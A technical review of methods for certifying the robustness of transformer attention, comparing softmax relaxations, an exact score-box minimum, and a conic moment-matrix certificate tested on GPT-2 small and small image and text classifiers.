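The four-step method bounds each weight separately, so the relaxation doesn't require the weights to add up to one. The head's output is an average of the values, so adding 10 to every value raises the true output by exactly 10. A verifier that uses only the lower limit of 0.063 for each of the three weights accounts for just 1.9 of that increase. The error grows with the size of any amount shared by all the values, even though that amount doesn't affect how much the output varies.

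DeepT imposes the missing constraint explicitly, and Shi and colleagues do not. In a zonotope every weight is an affine expression in shared symbols, so the constraint becomes a linear equation between symbols. Suppose that a verifier encloses two weights as

p₁ = ½ + e₁/4 + e₂/8 and p₂ = ½ − e₁/4 + e₃/8,

where e₂ and e₃ stand for the relaxation errors. As long as these two symbols vary independently, the sum of the weights ranges over [0.75, 1.25]. Requiring the sum to be 1 gives e₃ = −e₂. The verifier can substitute this and drop one symbol, and the sum is then exact. With more weights, the equation involves more symbols and can also narrow their ranges.

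Bonaert and colleagues used DeepT to certify sentences in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. For some of these sentences, checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### Keeping the curves

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, by Wei and colleagues, delays replacing curves with straight lines. For the constraints to describe a convex set, lower bounds only need to be convex and upper bounds concave. Several pieces of the softmax already have the right curvature, so the verifier can use them without approximation.

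The exponential-reciprocal (ER) bounds split the softmax into a sum of exponentials and a reciprocal, as DeepT does. The lower bound on a weight replaces the exponentials with chords and keeps the reciprocal as it is. The upper bound keeps the sum of exponentials and replaces the reciprocal with its chord.

Their other construction takes the logarithm of the weight. The function LSE(x) = log(e^x₁ + … + e^x_K), called log-sum-exp, is convex, and

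p₁ = exp(s₁ − LSE(s)).

The exponent is concave in the scores, so for the upper bound the verifier keeps it and replaces only the outer exponential with its chord. For the lower bound, the verifier keeps the outer exponential and replaces the exponentials inside the logarithm with their chords, which gives e^s₁ divided by the sum of the chords. A variant called LSE\* first subtracts the score whose interval has the highest midpoint from every score. This puts most of the exponentials on the flatter part of their curve, but the differences have wider ranges than the scores.

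At equal scores in the three-key case, where the true weight is 0.333, the formulas give these values:

| Bounds on p₁ | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.063 | 0.787 |
| Linear, step by step | 0.117 | 0.907 |
| ER | 0.117 | 0.701 |
| LSE | 0.216 | 0.540 |

Wei and colleagues prove that, for any number of keys and at every point of the box, the LSE upper bound is at least as tight as the ER upper bound, which is at least as tight as the linear one. For the lower bounds, ER is always at least as tight as the linear bound, but the proof that LSE improves on ER covers only two keys, and there are exceptions with more keys.

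They measured the average error on random boxes of scores. The LSE upper bound had about half the error of the ER upper bound, regardless of the number of keys. For weights that tended to be small, the linear upper bound had at least ten times the error of the constant bound. For the same weights, the better of the LSE and LSE\* lower bounds reduced the error by a factor of 2.5 or more compared with ER, but it gave no improvement for a weight that dominated its row.

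CROWN needs one plane on each side, so it can't use a curved bound directly. Wei and colleagues therefore take the tangent plane at the midpoint of the score box. This way the verifier linearises once, at the end, instead of after every operation. They compared the planes on three image classifiers with self-attention, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) to resist attacks. The table gives the percentage of the first 500 test images that the verifier certified with each plane when every pixel could change by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

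| Network (accuracy) | Linear, step by step | ER | LSE | LSE\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2%) | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| Medium (98.2%) | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Large (99%) | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |

The gains on text were much smaller. For a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2, the new planes raised the share of sentences certified by at most 2.2 percentage points over the old ones, and did not raise it at the two smallest radii. LSE did better than LSE\* on this classifier, the reverse of the result on images. Since each kind of plane succeeds on some inputs where the others fail, Wei and colleagues suggest running several of them.

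### One plane for the whole softmax

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) skips the decomposition and bounds each weight directly between two linear functions of all the scores. The usual way of choosing a bounding line depends on whether the function curves up, down or both ways over the input's range, which gives three cases for each score and up to 3ⁿ cases for n scores. GaLileo avoids this growth by choosing the slope for each score separately, with the other scores held at one corner of the box. A weight rises with its own score and falls with every other, so the corners where it is smallest and largest are known in advance.

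The paper compares its certified radii with those of Shi and colleagues on ten sentences per model, perturbing one word at a time. Its radii are 1.00 to 1.38 times as large on SST and 1.13 to 2.91 times as large on Yelp, with similar running times. The abstract gives the maximum as 3.24, but no ratio in the published comparison is that high.

A more serious problem is that the lower plane, as printed, isn't always a lower bound. Suppose there are two keys, with s₁ in [0, 1] and s₂ in [−1, 0]. The weight of the first key is smallest when both scores are 0, where it equals 0.5. The paper's general formula uses the smallest slope along each edge from that corner, which is 0.197 for both scores. At the opposite corner, where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the plane's value is therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.197 = 0.893, which is above the true weight of 0.881. The paper's tighter formula, which is specific to the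 softmax, overshoots further, to 0.962.

The error comes from the step that separates the coordinates. Moving one score towards its limit reduces the effect of the other, so the two increases measured from the corner add up to more than the real increase. The printed proof counts the function's full rise once for each coordinate. Unless the implementation used a different formula, the radii in these experiments are not certificates. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) states that the code is not public, so readers can't easily check the formula.

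Contrary to Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues describe DeepT as more precise but slower than the 2020 method, and their measurements support this. On six-layer Yelp models of the same width, DeepT took 48 seconds and gave an average Euclidean radius of 0.088, while the 2020 method took 27 seconds and gave a radius of 0.0056. The two tests may have used different sentences, but that alone is unlikely to explain an almost 16-fold difference in radius.

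### The exact minimum over a box of scores

Rezazadeh and Davoodi start from the quantity needed for verification. When back-substitution reaches an attention row, the margin depends on the row through a weighted sum c₁p₁ + … + c_K p_K, where K is the number of keys, pⱼ is the attention weight on key j, and cⱼ is the contribution to the margin if the token attended only to key j. If the coefficients are fixed and each score has its own interval, the exact minimum of this sum can be computed quickly, without first bounding the K weights and then combining them.

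To find the minimum, write yⱼ = e^sⱼ, which ranges over a positive interval [Lⱼ, Uⱼ]. The sum becomes a ratio:

R(y) = (c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K).

When only yᵢ varies, the ratio has the form (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D), where A and D collect the fixed terms. Its derivative is (cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)², whose sign does not depend on yᵢ, so we can always move yᵢ to one of its two endpoints without raising the ratio. If we start from any minimum and do this for each coordinate in turn, we reach a corner of the box with the same value.

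A box has 2^K corners, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 128 keys, so the verifier cannot try them all. To narrow the search, let ρ be the minimum. Since R(y) ≥ ρ everywhere in the box, multiplying by the positive denominator gives

(c₁ − ρ)y₁ + … + (c_K − ρ)y_K ≥ 0,

with equality at the minimum. The point that minimises R therefore also minimises this linear expression, and there each coordinate can be set independently. If cⱼ is below ρ, yⱼ must be at its upper end, and if cⱼ is above ρ, yⱼ must be at its lower end. If cⱼ equals ρ, the choice makes no difference.

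Intuitively, ρ is the average that the head produces at its worst, and the average falls when keys below it gain weight and keys above it lose weight. Once the keys are in order of their coefficients, the only unknown is where to switch from upper to lower ends. There are K + 1 possible places, which gives the algorithm:

1. Sort the keys by coefficient, from smallest to largest.
2. Compute Lⱼ and Uⱼ for each key, after subtracting the largest upper score limit from all the limits. This prevents numerical overflow and leaves the ratios unchanged.
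3. Compute running totals of Uⱼ and cⱼUⱼ from the front of the list, and of Lⱼ and cⱼLⱼ from the back.
4. For each of the K + 1 switching places, form the ratio from these totals, and return the smallest.

Sorting takes most of the running time, which is proportional to K log K. To get the maximum, the verifier reverses the signs of the coefficients and of the result. As Rezazadeh and Davoodi note, mathematicians have long known that such ratios reach their extremes at corners. They contribute the reduction to K + 1 candidates and its use in a verifier.

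In the three-key case, let the coefficients be 0, 1 and 2, so that the verifier needs the minimum of p₂ + 2p₃. There are four candidates:

| Keys with scores at 1 (the rest at −1) | p₂ + 2p₃ |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| key 1 | 3/(e² + 2) = 0.320 |
| keys 1 and 2 | (e² + 2)/(2e² + 1) = 0.595 |
| all three | 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.320. The methods that bound the weights first fall short of it:

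| Information about the weights | Lower bound on p₂ + 2p₃ |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds, step by step | 0.175 |
| Separate intervals | 0.190 |
| Separate intervals, and a sum of one | 0.276 |
| Exact minimum over the score box | 0.320 |

The separate intervals put both p₂ and p₃ at 0.063, which leaves 0.873 for p₁, above its maximum of 0.787. With the constraint on the sum added, p₁ is at most 0.787, p₃ stays at 0.063, and p₂ takes the remaining 0.150. But p₁ reaches 0.787 only when the other two scores are both −1, which makes p₂ and p₃ equal at 0.107 each. The intervals and the sum together therefore still allow weights that no scores in the box produce.

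### What the exact minimum certifies

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the verifier Vertex-CROWN around this algorithm. It uses CROWN to find the score intervals and a lower bound for each coefficient, solves every row exactly, and adds up the results. Replacing the true coefficients with their lower bounds is sound because the weights are never negative.

The first tests on real images used small MNIST classifiers with one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. Each image became 16 tokens of 7 × 7 pixels or 49 tokens of 4 × 4 pixels, and every pixel could vary by the stated radius. The binary task was to tell 0 from 1.

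| Task | Radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

These percentages cover only correctly classified images. This hardly matters for the binary models, which are about 99 per cent accurate. The ten-class models are 87.5 per cent accurate, so 12.9 per cent of their correctly classified images is about 11 per cent of all images. The gain also varies between training runs. For the binary 16-token model at radius 0.03, resampling the three training runs gave gains from 39 to 67 percentage points.

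With ten classes, the verifier has to prove that all nine margins are positive to certify an image. Using the exact softmax still raises the average certified margin at radius 0.03 from −30.8 to −7.4, but a negative bound can't certify an image.

In a full transformer block, the verifier must also relax operations after the attention layer. Rezazadeh and Davoodi trained blocks with attention, a residual connection and a ReLU part on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. For each rival class, they used the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds. The rates below cover the first 100 test images in each of five training runs and count misclassified images as failures. Accuracy was 70.8 per cent for the larger block and 67.2 per cent for the smaller one.

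| Block | Radius | CROWN | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 32, four heads | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Width 32, four heads | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Width 32, four heads | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Width 16, two heads | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |

The exact softmax improved the bound for 31 per cent of the correctly classified images at radius 0.01 and for 99.7 per cent at radius 0.02. A larger radius widens the score intervals, which makes the older relaxation looser and leaves more room for improvement.

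A comparison with α-CROWN and with branch and bound used smaller attention blocks. The branch-and-bound verifier had 600 seconds per case, and any case it didn't finish counted as uncertified.

| Block | Radius | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 keys, width 16 | 0.05 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 4 keys, width 32 | 0.03 | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| With residual connection | 0.03 | 41.0% | not run | 33.7% |
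| With residual connection | 0.05 | 6.7% | not run | 16.3% |

Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case, α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds on average. The first two rows use synthetic blocks with 24 cases each, so the difference between 62.5 and 50 per cent is three cases. In the third row, Vertex-CROWN did worse than α-CROWN, although the abstract claims that it consistently matches or outperforms α-CROWN. With a residual connection and a small radius, tuning the slopes throughout the network helped more than solving the softmax exactly.

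The speed advantage also shrinks in a full block. On MNIST blocks of width 32, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, about eleven times as long as CROWN alone. Sorting and running totals took roughly 0.0002 seconds of this, and almost all the rest went into computing the score intervals, the coefficients and the bounds for the later layers.

### The limit for score intervals

No other method can get a better lower bound from the same inputs, which are the coefficients and the score intervals. A valid bound must hold for every combination of scores in the box, and one of those combinations produces the exact minimum, so any higher bound would be false there. Rezazadeh and Davoodi state this as a corollary of their theorem. The corollary applies to every relaxation of the softmax, as long as the coefficients are fixed and the scores are known only through separate intervals.

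In synthetic tests, they generated 600 cases for each number of keys and compared the certified margin with the lowest margin an attack found. With four keys, the average gap was 0.525 when the verifier used the LSE bounds and 0.456 when it used the exact minimum. With 128 keys, the average gaps were 0.677 and 0.543, and neither method certified any cases. Eliminating the softmax relaxation error within the box therefore leaves about four fifths of the gap at 128 keys. Part of this remainder may reflect attacks that missed the true worst case, and the rest comes from treating the scores as independent of one another and of the values.

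## Losing the link between where a head attends and what it reads

In an attention head, a token's key determines how much attention the token receives, and its value is what the head reads from it. Both are linear functions of the same vector, so perturbing that vector changes the token's attention weight and value together. A verifier that computes separate ranges for the weight and the value loses this link. It then has to allow for the most harmful weight together with the most harmful value, even if no input produces both.

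Taking the exact minimum over a box of scores also loses the link between scores and values. Rezazadeh and Davoodi first replace every value coefficient with its lower bound and then look for the worst scores, but the inputs that produce those scores may have values well above the lower bounds.

### A key that gains score as it loses value

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, a preprint by Masoud Ataei, isolates the loss in a head with two keys. The query and the second key are fixed. The first key moves along a line segment, and a number t between −ρ and ρ gives its position.

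| Key | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Moving key | λt | −2t |
| Fixed key | 0 | −1 |

The constant λ sets how strongly the movement affects the score. If p is the attention weight of the moving key, the head's output is

−2t·p − (1 − p) = −1 + p(1 − 2t), with p = 1/(1 + e^(−λt)).

Ataei looks for the largest possible output; reversing all the signs gives the smallest. Let λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1. Lowering t raises the value of the moving key but reduces its weight. The effect on the value is stronger, so the output is largest at t = −0.1, where the weight is 0.4875 and the value is 0.2. This gives an output of −1 + 0.4875 × 1.2 = −0.415.

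Now suppose the verifier knows only that the weight lies between 0.4875 and 0.5125 and the value between −0.2 and 0.2. Its upper bound is −1 + 0.5125 × 1.2 = −0.385. To reach this output, the key would have to be at t = 0.1 to get the weight and at t = −0.1 to get the value. The gap is 0.030, and in general it is

(1 + 2ρ) · tanh(λρ/2).

The tanh factor is the width of the weight's range. The factor 1 + 2ρ is the difference between the moving key's best value and the fixed key's value.

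A more careful calculation from the same ranges can't reduce this gap, as a second head shows. In this head, the first key moves within a square, and its score depends on one coordinate while its value depends on the other.

| | Key on a segment | Key in a square |
|---|---|---|
| Score range of the moving key | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Value range of the moving key | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
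| Largest true output | −0.415 | −0.385 |
| Lowest valid bound from the ranges | −0.385 | −0.385 |

In the square, one corner has both the highest score and the highest value, so the output reaches −0.385. A method that uses only the ranges gets the same data for both heads, so it must return the same bound. If that bound is valid for the square, it is at least 0.030 too high for the segment. This also applies to Rezazadeh and Davoodi's algorithm, although it gives the tightest possible bound for fixed coefficients and separate score intervals.

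### A gap that shrinks no faster than the effect

Reducing the radius makes this gap smaller, but the output's range of movement shrinks at the same rate. With λ = 0.5, the formulas give:

| ρ | Gap | Range of the true output | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0300 | 0.1750 | 17.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.00255 | 0.01750 | 14.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.000251 | 0.001750 | 14.3% |

As the radius ρ shrinks, the relative gap approaches one seventh rather than zero. Ataei calls a certificate first-order accurate if its gap shrinks in proportion to the radius, and second-order accurate if it shrinks in proportion to the radius squared. The error here is first-order because it is the product of an uncertainty in the weight, which is proportional to ρ, and a difference between values, which stays near 1 however small ρ is.

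With a second-order certificate, the relative gap goes to zero as the radius does. Making the absolute gap 100 times smaller requires a radius only 10 times smaller, compared with 100 times smaller for a first-order certificate. Even a perfect certificate's bound on how far the output moves grows roughly in proportion to the radius, because the model itself is that sensitive.

Ataei also gives a general first-order certificate that uses only ranges. It sets every value to its maximum and starts from the attention weights at the midpoints of the score intervals. It then moves attention from the keys with the lowest values to those with the highest, as far as the weight intervals and a limit on the total change allow. Once the ranges are known, the calculation takes 1.4 seconds for a million keys. The gap is at most the score width times half the spread of the values, whatever the number of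 keys. In the two-key example, this bound is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, twice the actual gap.

### Keeping the products as variables

To keep the link, a relaxation needs some record of which weights occur with which values. Ataei records this in a *moment matrix*, a table of products.

1. List the unknowns: the coordinates of every token's perturbation, and the attention weight of every key. Add the constant 1 to the list.
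2. Make a matrix with one row and one column for each item. For an actual input, every entry is the product of its row's item and its column's item.
3. Treat the entries as free variables and require only that the matrix be symmetric and positive semidefinite. This means that every weighted combination of the items has a nonnegative square, as it would for an actual input.
4. Write each attention score and the head's output as linear functions of the entries. This is possible because a score contains products of query and key perturbations, the output contains products of weights and value perturbations, and all these products are now entries of the matrix.

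The matrix of an actual input also has rank one, because all its products come from a single list of numbers. The relaxation drops this condition because it isn't convex. It therefore allows matrices that behave like averages over a mixture of inputs. In a mixture, the average of the product of two quantities can differ from the product of their averages. The difference is their covariance, which positive semidefiniteness limits to at most the product of their standard deviations.

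The softmax needs separate constraints. The logarithm g of an attention weight is the key's score minus the log-sum-exp of all the scores, so the true weight is e^g. The relaxation keeps the lower bound, weight ≥ e^g, exactly because the region above the exponential curve is convex. Solvers handle this constraint using the exponential cone. The region below the curve is not convex, so the relaxation uses the chord, which Ataei calls the secant, as the upper bound. The weights must also sum to one.

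Another constraint limits how much a weight can vary within a mixture. If a weight p lies between l and u, then (p − l)(u − p) ≥ 0, which means p² ≤ (l + u)p − lu. Since p² is an entry of the matrix, this inequality is linear.

In the two-key example, the matrix contains t² and the product p·t, and t² is at most 0.01. To get the best value, the average of t must be −0.1. The square of this average is already 0.01, so t cannot vary and p·t must equal −0.1p. The score is then −0.05, and the softmax constraints force the weight down to 0.4875. The relaxation can no longer combine a weight of 0.5125 with a value of 0.2. When Ataei solved the relaxation on this example, the result matched the true maximum to solver precision.

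### Where the remaining error comes from

On other heads the relaxation does leave a gap. Ataei proves that it is at most the sum of three terms:

- **Secant error.** The secant lies above the exponential by at most the larger endpoint weight times the squared width of the log-weight interval, divided by 8.
- **Covariance of query and key.** A mixture of inputs can shift a score by at most a constant times the product of the two perturbation radii. If the query is fixed, this term is zero.
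- **Covariance of weight and value.** For each key, this adds at most half the width of the weight's range times the largest change in the key's value.

Each term multiplies two quantities that shrink with the radius ρ, so the total is second order in ρ. In the two-key example, the terms add up to about 0.0026 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.000026 at ρ = 0.01. Using separate ranges gives gaps of 0.030 and 0.0026 at the same radii.

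How much the secant error changes the output depends on the key's value. Suppose the relaxation gives a key 0.01 more attention than the softmax would. Because the weights sum to one, that extra attention comes from all the keys in proportion to their true weights. The output therefore changes by 0.01 times the difference between the key's value and the average value under the true weights. If the value is 2 above the average, the bound rises by 0.02. If it is below the average, extra attention cannot raise the bound.

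Ataei uses this to define the *value-weighted slack*, the most that misplaced attention can add to the output. Ataei computes it by taking the keys in order of how far their values can exceed the lowest certified output, and giving each the extra attention its secant error allows until the total reaches a limit. A key with a loose softmax bound but a low value adds nothing to the slack. This makes a large difference in trained heads, where most of the secant error is on keys with little attention and low values.

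This relaxation also can't do better than second order. If the example's moving key ranges over a disc, with its score depending on one axis and its value on the other, the worst case falls inside the score interval, where the secant is strictly above the curve. For λ = 0.5, the gap divided by ρ² was between 0.0080 and 0.0122 for radii from 0.0125 to 0.2, and Ataei proves that this ratio can't fall below 1/130, or about 0.0077, as the radius goes to zero.

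### Measurements on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested the certificates on all 144 heads (12 layers of 12) of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI published in 2019. The inputs were five plain English sentences of 19 to 22 tokens. The normalised vector that the head reads for each token could move within a ball around its original value. The ball's radius was a fixed fraction, the *relative radius*, of the vector's length. The certificates bounded the head's output along the direction of its unperturbed output.

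When the query is fixed, we can compute the exact worst case and compare the relaxed bound with it. The head's output is a weighted average, so it exceeds a threshold θ exactly when the sum of e^s · (h − θ) over all keys is positive, where s is the key's score and h its value. Each term depends on a single token, so the verifier can maximise the terms one at a time while keeping each key's score and value together. The largest output is the θ at which these maxima sum to zero. In the two-key example, this is θ = −0.415, because the fixed key then contributes −0.585 and the moving key contributes at most e^(−0.05) × 0.615 = 0.585.

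When the query also moves, the reference is the highest output that a search found, so the measured gap may overstate the true one. The search appears reliable, because with a fixed query it matched the exact worst case to within a billionth of the spread of the values in all 2,880 cases below.

The table gives median relative gaps for queries at the fifth token of each sentence, with 720 cases in each row. "Ranges" is the first-order certificate.

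| Query | Relative radius | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ranges | Conic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.002 | 570% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 0.005 | 740% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 18.1% | 1.0% |
| Fixed | 0.01 | 1,120% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
| Fixed | 0.02 | 1,680% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Moving | 0.001 | 720% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.93% |
| Moving | 0.002 | 910% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
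| Moving | 0.005 | 1,530% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| Moving | 0.01 | 1,920% | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

The first-order certificate's relative gap is nearly the same at every radius, while the conic certificate's grows roughly in proportion to the radius, as the theory predicts. To test this more directly, Ataei fitted the slope of log gap against log radius for each head and sentence. A slope of 1 means the gap is first order in the radius, and a slope of 2 means it is second order. With a moving query and radii up to 0.005, the median slopes were 2.04 for the conic certificate and 1.06 for the first-order one. With a fixed query and the gap measured against the exact worst case, they were 2.04 and 1.04.

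The conic certificate was tighter than both CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, and at least twice as tight in 96 per cent of them. With a fixed query, the median gap of the two older methods was 3.8 to 4.7 times as large as the conic certificate's. With a moving query, the ratio for CROWN rose from 7.8 at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest. Longer tuning didn't help α-CROWN on the cases from one sentence, where using between 20 and 500 steps at two learning rates changed the median ratio by less than 0.1 per cent.

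But CROWN and α-CROWN also appear to be second-order accurate. Their median slope was 2.11 with a fixed query and 2.39 with a moving one, so the gap grew faster than the square of the radius over the range Ataei tested. A likely reason is that linear bound propagation writes weights and values as linear functions of the same perturbation, which keeps the link between them to first order and loses only the nonlinear part. No one has proved an order of accuracy for this method.

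This explains why the first-order certificate is looser than CROWN at small radii and tighter at large ones. With a moving query, CROWN's relative gap grows from 8.3 per cent at the smallest radius to 63.6 per cent at a radius of 0.005, while the gap for the certificate from ranges grows from 20.5 to 23.3 per cent. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's results on blocks with a residual connection fit this pattern: α-CROWN certified more cases at a radius of 0.03, and Vertex-CROWN certified more at 0.05. Vertex-CROWN also bounds scores and values separately, so it should do best where the linear bounds have become very loose.

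Two further tests support Ataei's account of where the error comes from. On small synthetic heads, the full relaxation gave slopes between 2.00 and 2.02. When the weaker condition p² ≤ p replaced the limit on how much a weight can vary, the slopes fell to between 1.10 and 1.35, so the moment matrix alone is not enough for second-order accuracy. On GPT-2, the gap had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the total secant error and 0.91 with a version of that error weighted by the values.

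### What the tests cover, and what they cost

These certificates don't prove anything about GPT-2's predictions, because each test covers only the computation from one head's input vectors to that head's output. The perturbations are applied after layer normalisation, and each normalised token can move independently within its own ball. A change to one word of the input would instead move the tokens in later layers in related ways.

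The radii are small. GPT-2's attention weights are so sensitive that at a relative radius of 0.01, with a moving query, the certified upper limit of a typical head's least certain weight is about 14 times its lower limit. At this radius, Ataei also tested queries at the ninth and thirteenth tokens, and the median relative gap over the three positions was 13.5 per cent. At a radius of 0.02 it was 21.2 per cent, and the relaxation came within 10 per cent in only 24 per cent of cases. Efficient methods cannot avoid some looseness at large radii on the hardest heads, since the problem is NP-hard over boxes. This difficulty would not arise for a head whose attention clearly favours one key, but the score intervals certified this in only two of 6,480 cases.

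The cost also rises quickly with the length of the context:

| Query position | Keys | Side of the matrix | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth token | 5 | 966 | 22 seconds |
| Ninth token | 9 | 1,738 | 115 seconds |
| Thirteenth token | 13 | 2,510 | 382 seconds |

CROWN needed 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case at the fifth token, and α-CROWN needed 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. Ataei describes a smaller relaxation with one matrix per key. Its size grows only linearly with the number of keys, and it has the same proven error bound. He did not measure how much accuracy it loses.

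Solvers for such problems also return approximate answers, and an upper bound that is even slightly too low is invalid. In 230 of 60,154 instances in a preliminary run, the solver's answer was below a value the problem attains. Ataei therefore uses the solver's output to compute a bound that is valid even if that output is inexact. He adds an allowance for rounding, though he notes that this isn't a full proof in interval arithmetic. The code is public, but the paper is a preprint by one author.

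### Which operation causes the most looseness?

Researchers disagree about the main obstacle to verifying attention. Rezazadeh and Davoodi write that softmax attention makes transformers harder to verify than feedforward networks, and Zhang and colleagues designed GaLileo around a better bound for the softmax. Liu and colleagues emphasise dot products, both between queries and keys and between attention weights and values. Ataei attributes the difficulty to the query-key products alone and explicitly rules out the softmax.

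The argument that the softmax makes the relaxation loose rests on how much the certificates improve when its bounds are tightened. Vertex-CROWN, which solves the softmax exactly, certified far more MNIST images than CROWN did. But it also fixes the values at their lower bounds, which avoids the planes that CROWN places around each product of an attention weight and a value, so the improvement can't be attributed to the softmax alone.

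The exact solution also gains much less over a competing softmax bound. Rezazadeh and Davoodi wrote their own version of GaLileo's bound and compared it with the exact softmax on synthetic attention rows. The average distance between the certified margin and the best attack was as follows:

| Keys | GaLileo-style bound | Exact softmax | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.471 | 0.456 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.523 | 0.497 | 5% |
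| 16 | 0.553 | 0.521 | 6% |

Their appendix also separates the sources of looseness on very small examples, with a perturbation radius of 0.20. The first column of numbers shows how much the exact softmax improves on the log-sum-exp (LSE) bounds of Wei and colleagues. The last column shows the remaining gap.

| Example | Gain from exact softmax | Independent scores | Separate value bounds | Separate rows | Later ReLU | Remaining gap |
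|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention row | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.157 | – | – | 0.205 |
| Two rows with a residual connection | 0.168 | 0.228 | – | 0.151 | – | 0.379 |
| Attention followed by a ReLU | – | – | – | – | 0.625 | 0.625 |

In the single-row example, bounding the values separately from the scores accounts for 77 per cent of the remaining gap. Adding back the error of the LSE bounds brings the total to 0.253, and the softmax contributes about 19 per cent of that. In the two-row example, the softmax contributes about 31 per cent of the total, and treating the scores as independent contributes 42 per cent. The appendix gives no separate figure for the values in the two-row example. Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that once the softmax is exact, value bounds and later layers are the main remaining sources of looseness.

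This is the most direct evidence on the lost link, but it is limited. The examples use random weights and two-dimensional inputs, and the reference values come from a dense grid search, which can miss the true worst case. The proportions could be quite different in a trained transformer.

Liu and colleagues emphasize dot products because these are the most frequent nonlinear operation in self-attention and have no counterpart in ordinary feedforward networks. That makes their relaxation worth improving, but it doesn't measure how much error the relaxation causes.

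Ataei relies on complexity theory. Finding the worst softmax output over a box of scores only takes sorting, but finding the worst output over a box of tokens is NP-hard once the query and a key both vary. This shows which operation makes the exact problem hard, but not which one makes a particular verifier loose, since a verifier may lose a lot of precision on a step that is easy to solve exactly.

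Ataei's measurements come closer to answering that question, because fixing the query removes the query-key products. At the three radii that appear in both halves of the GPT-2 table, letting the query move multiplies CROWN's relative gap by 9, 12 and 19, but the conic certificate's by only about 5. The products aren't the only cause of the increase, because a moving query also widens the log-weight intervals by a factor of about 2.4, which loosens the softmax bounds. Even with the query fixed, CROWN's gap is more than four times the conic certificate's.

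The ranking therefore depends on which inputs are perturbed and which relaxation the verifier already uses. Query-key products matter little when one word is perturbed in a one-layer model, but much more when every token is perturbed. The softmax matters most when its existing bounds are loose. In whole GPT-2 blocks, Ataei finds that most of the predicted excess comes from the feedforward activation and the products of weights and values, not from the query-key products.

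## Why heads in parallel give a non-convex output set, and when that matters

An attention layer runs several heads on the same tokens and adds up their outputs. To bound the whole layer, we need to distinguish three sets: the reachable set, its convex hull, and the *verifier's set*, the enclosure a verifier computes, usually by bounding each head separately. Each set contains the one before it. The hull adds unreachable points that are weighted averages of reachable ones, and the verifier's set adds points outside the hull.

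### The outputs of one head

A head's output is a weighted average of its values, so it lies in their convex hull. If the values are fixed, this hull is a polytope (a polygon in any number of dimensions), and each of its corners is one of the values. If the values change with the input, the outputs lie in the hull of all the values that inputs in the perturbation set can produce.

The reachable outputs usually fill only part of this hull. Take a head with three keys and one varying number x between −1 and 1:

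| Key | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −4x | (−1, 0) |
| Right | 4x | (1, 0) |
| Top | 0 | (0, 1) |

At x = −1 nearly all the attention goes to the left key, and the output is (−0.98, 0.02). At x = 1 the output is (0.98, 0.02). Between them the output follows an arc, because the weight of the top key rises to ⅓ at x = 0, where the output is (0, 0.33). The midpoint of the two end outputs is (0, 0.02), and no x produces it, because the first coordinate is zero only at x = 0. So even a single head can have a non-convex reachable set.

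The output set curves because the attention weights change. If they were fixed, the output would be linear in the tokens, and a convex perturbation set would give a convex set of outputs. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a head of this kind in a small transformer trained to multiply. The head gives a share α of its attention to one digit and 1 − α to another. Its possible outputs form a *Minkowski sum*, the set of all sums of one of the first digit's values scaled by α and one of the second digit's values scaled by 1 − α.

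### If every head could choose its weights

With several heads, the layer adds W₁o₁ + … + W_H o_H, where o_h is the output of head h and W_h is that head's block of the output matrix. Each term lies in its own polytope, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of these polytopes. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of the vision transformer DINOv2. They add that if every head can produce every combination of attention weights, the outputs fill the whole Minkowski sum, except for boundary points that softmax can approach but not reach.

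A Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, because the midpoint of two sums is the sum of the midpoints of each head's two contributions, and each of those midpoints lies in that head's set. If each head's weights could vary freely and independently of the other heads', the output set would therefore be convex.

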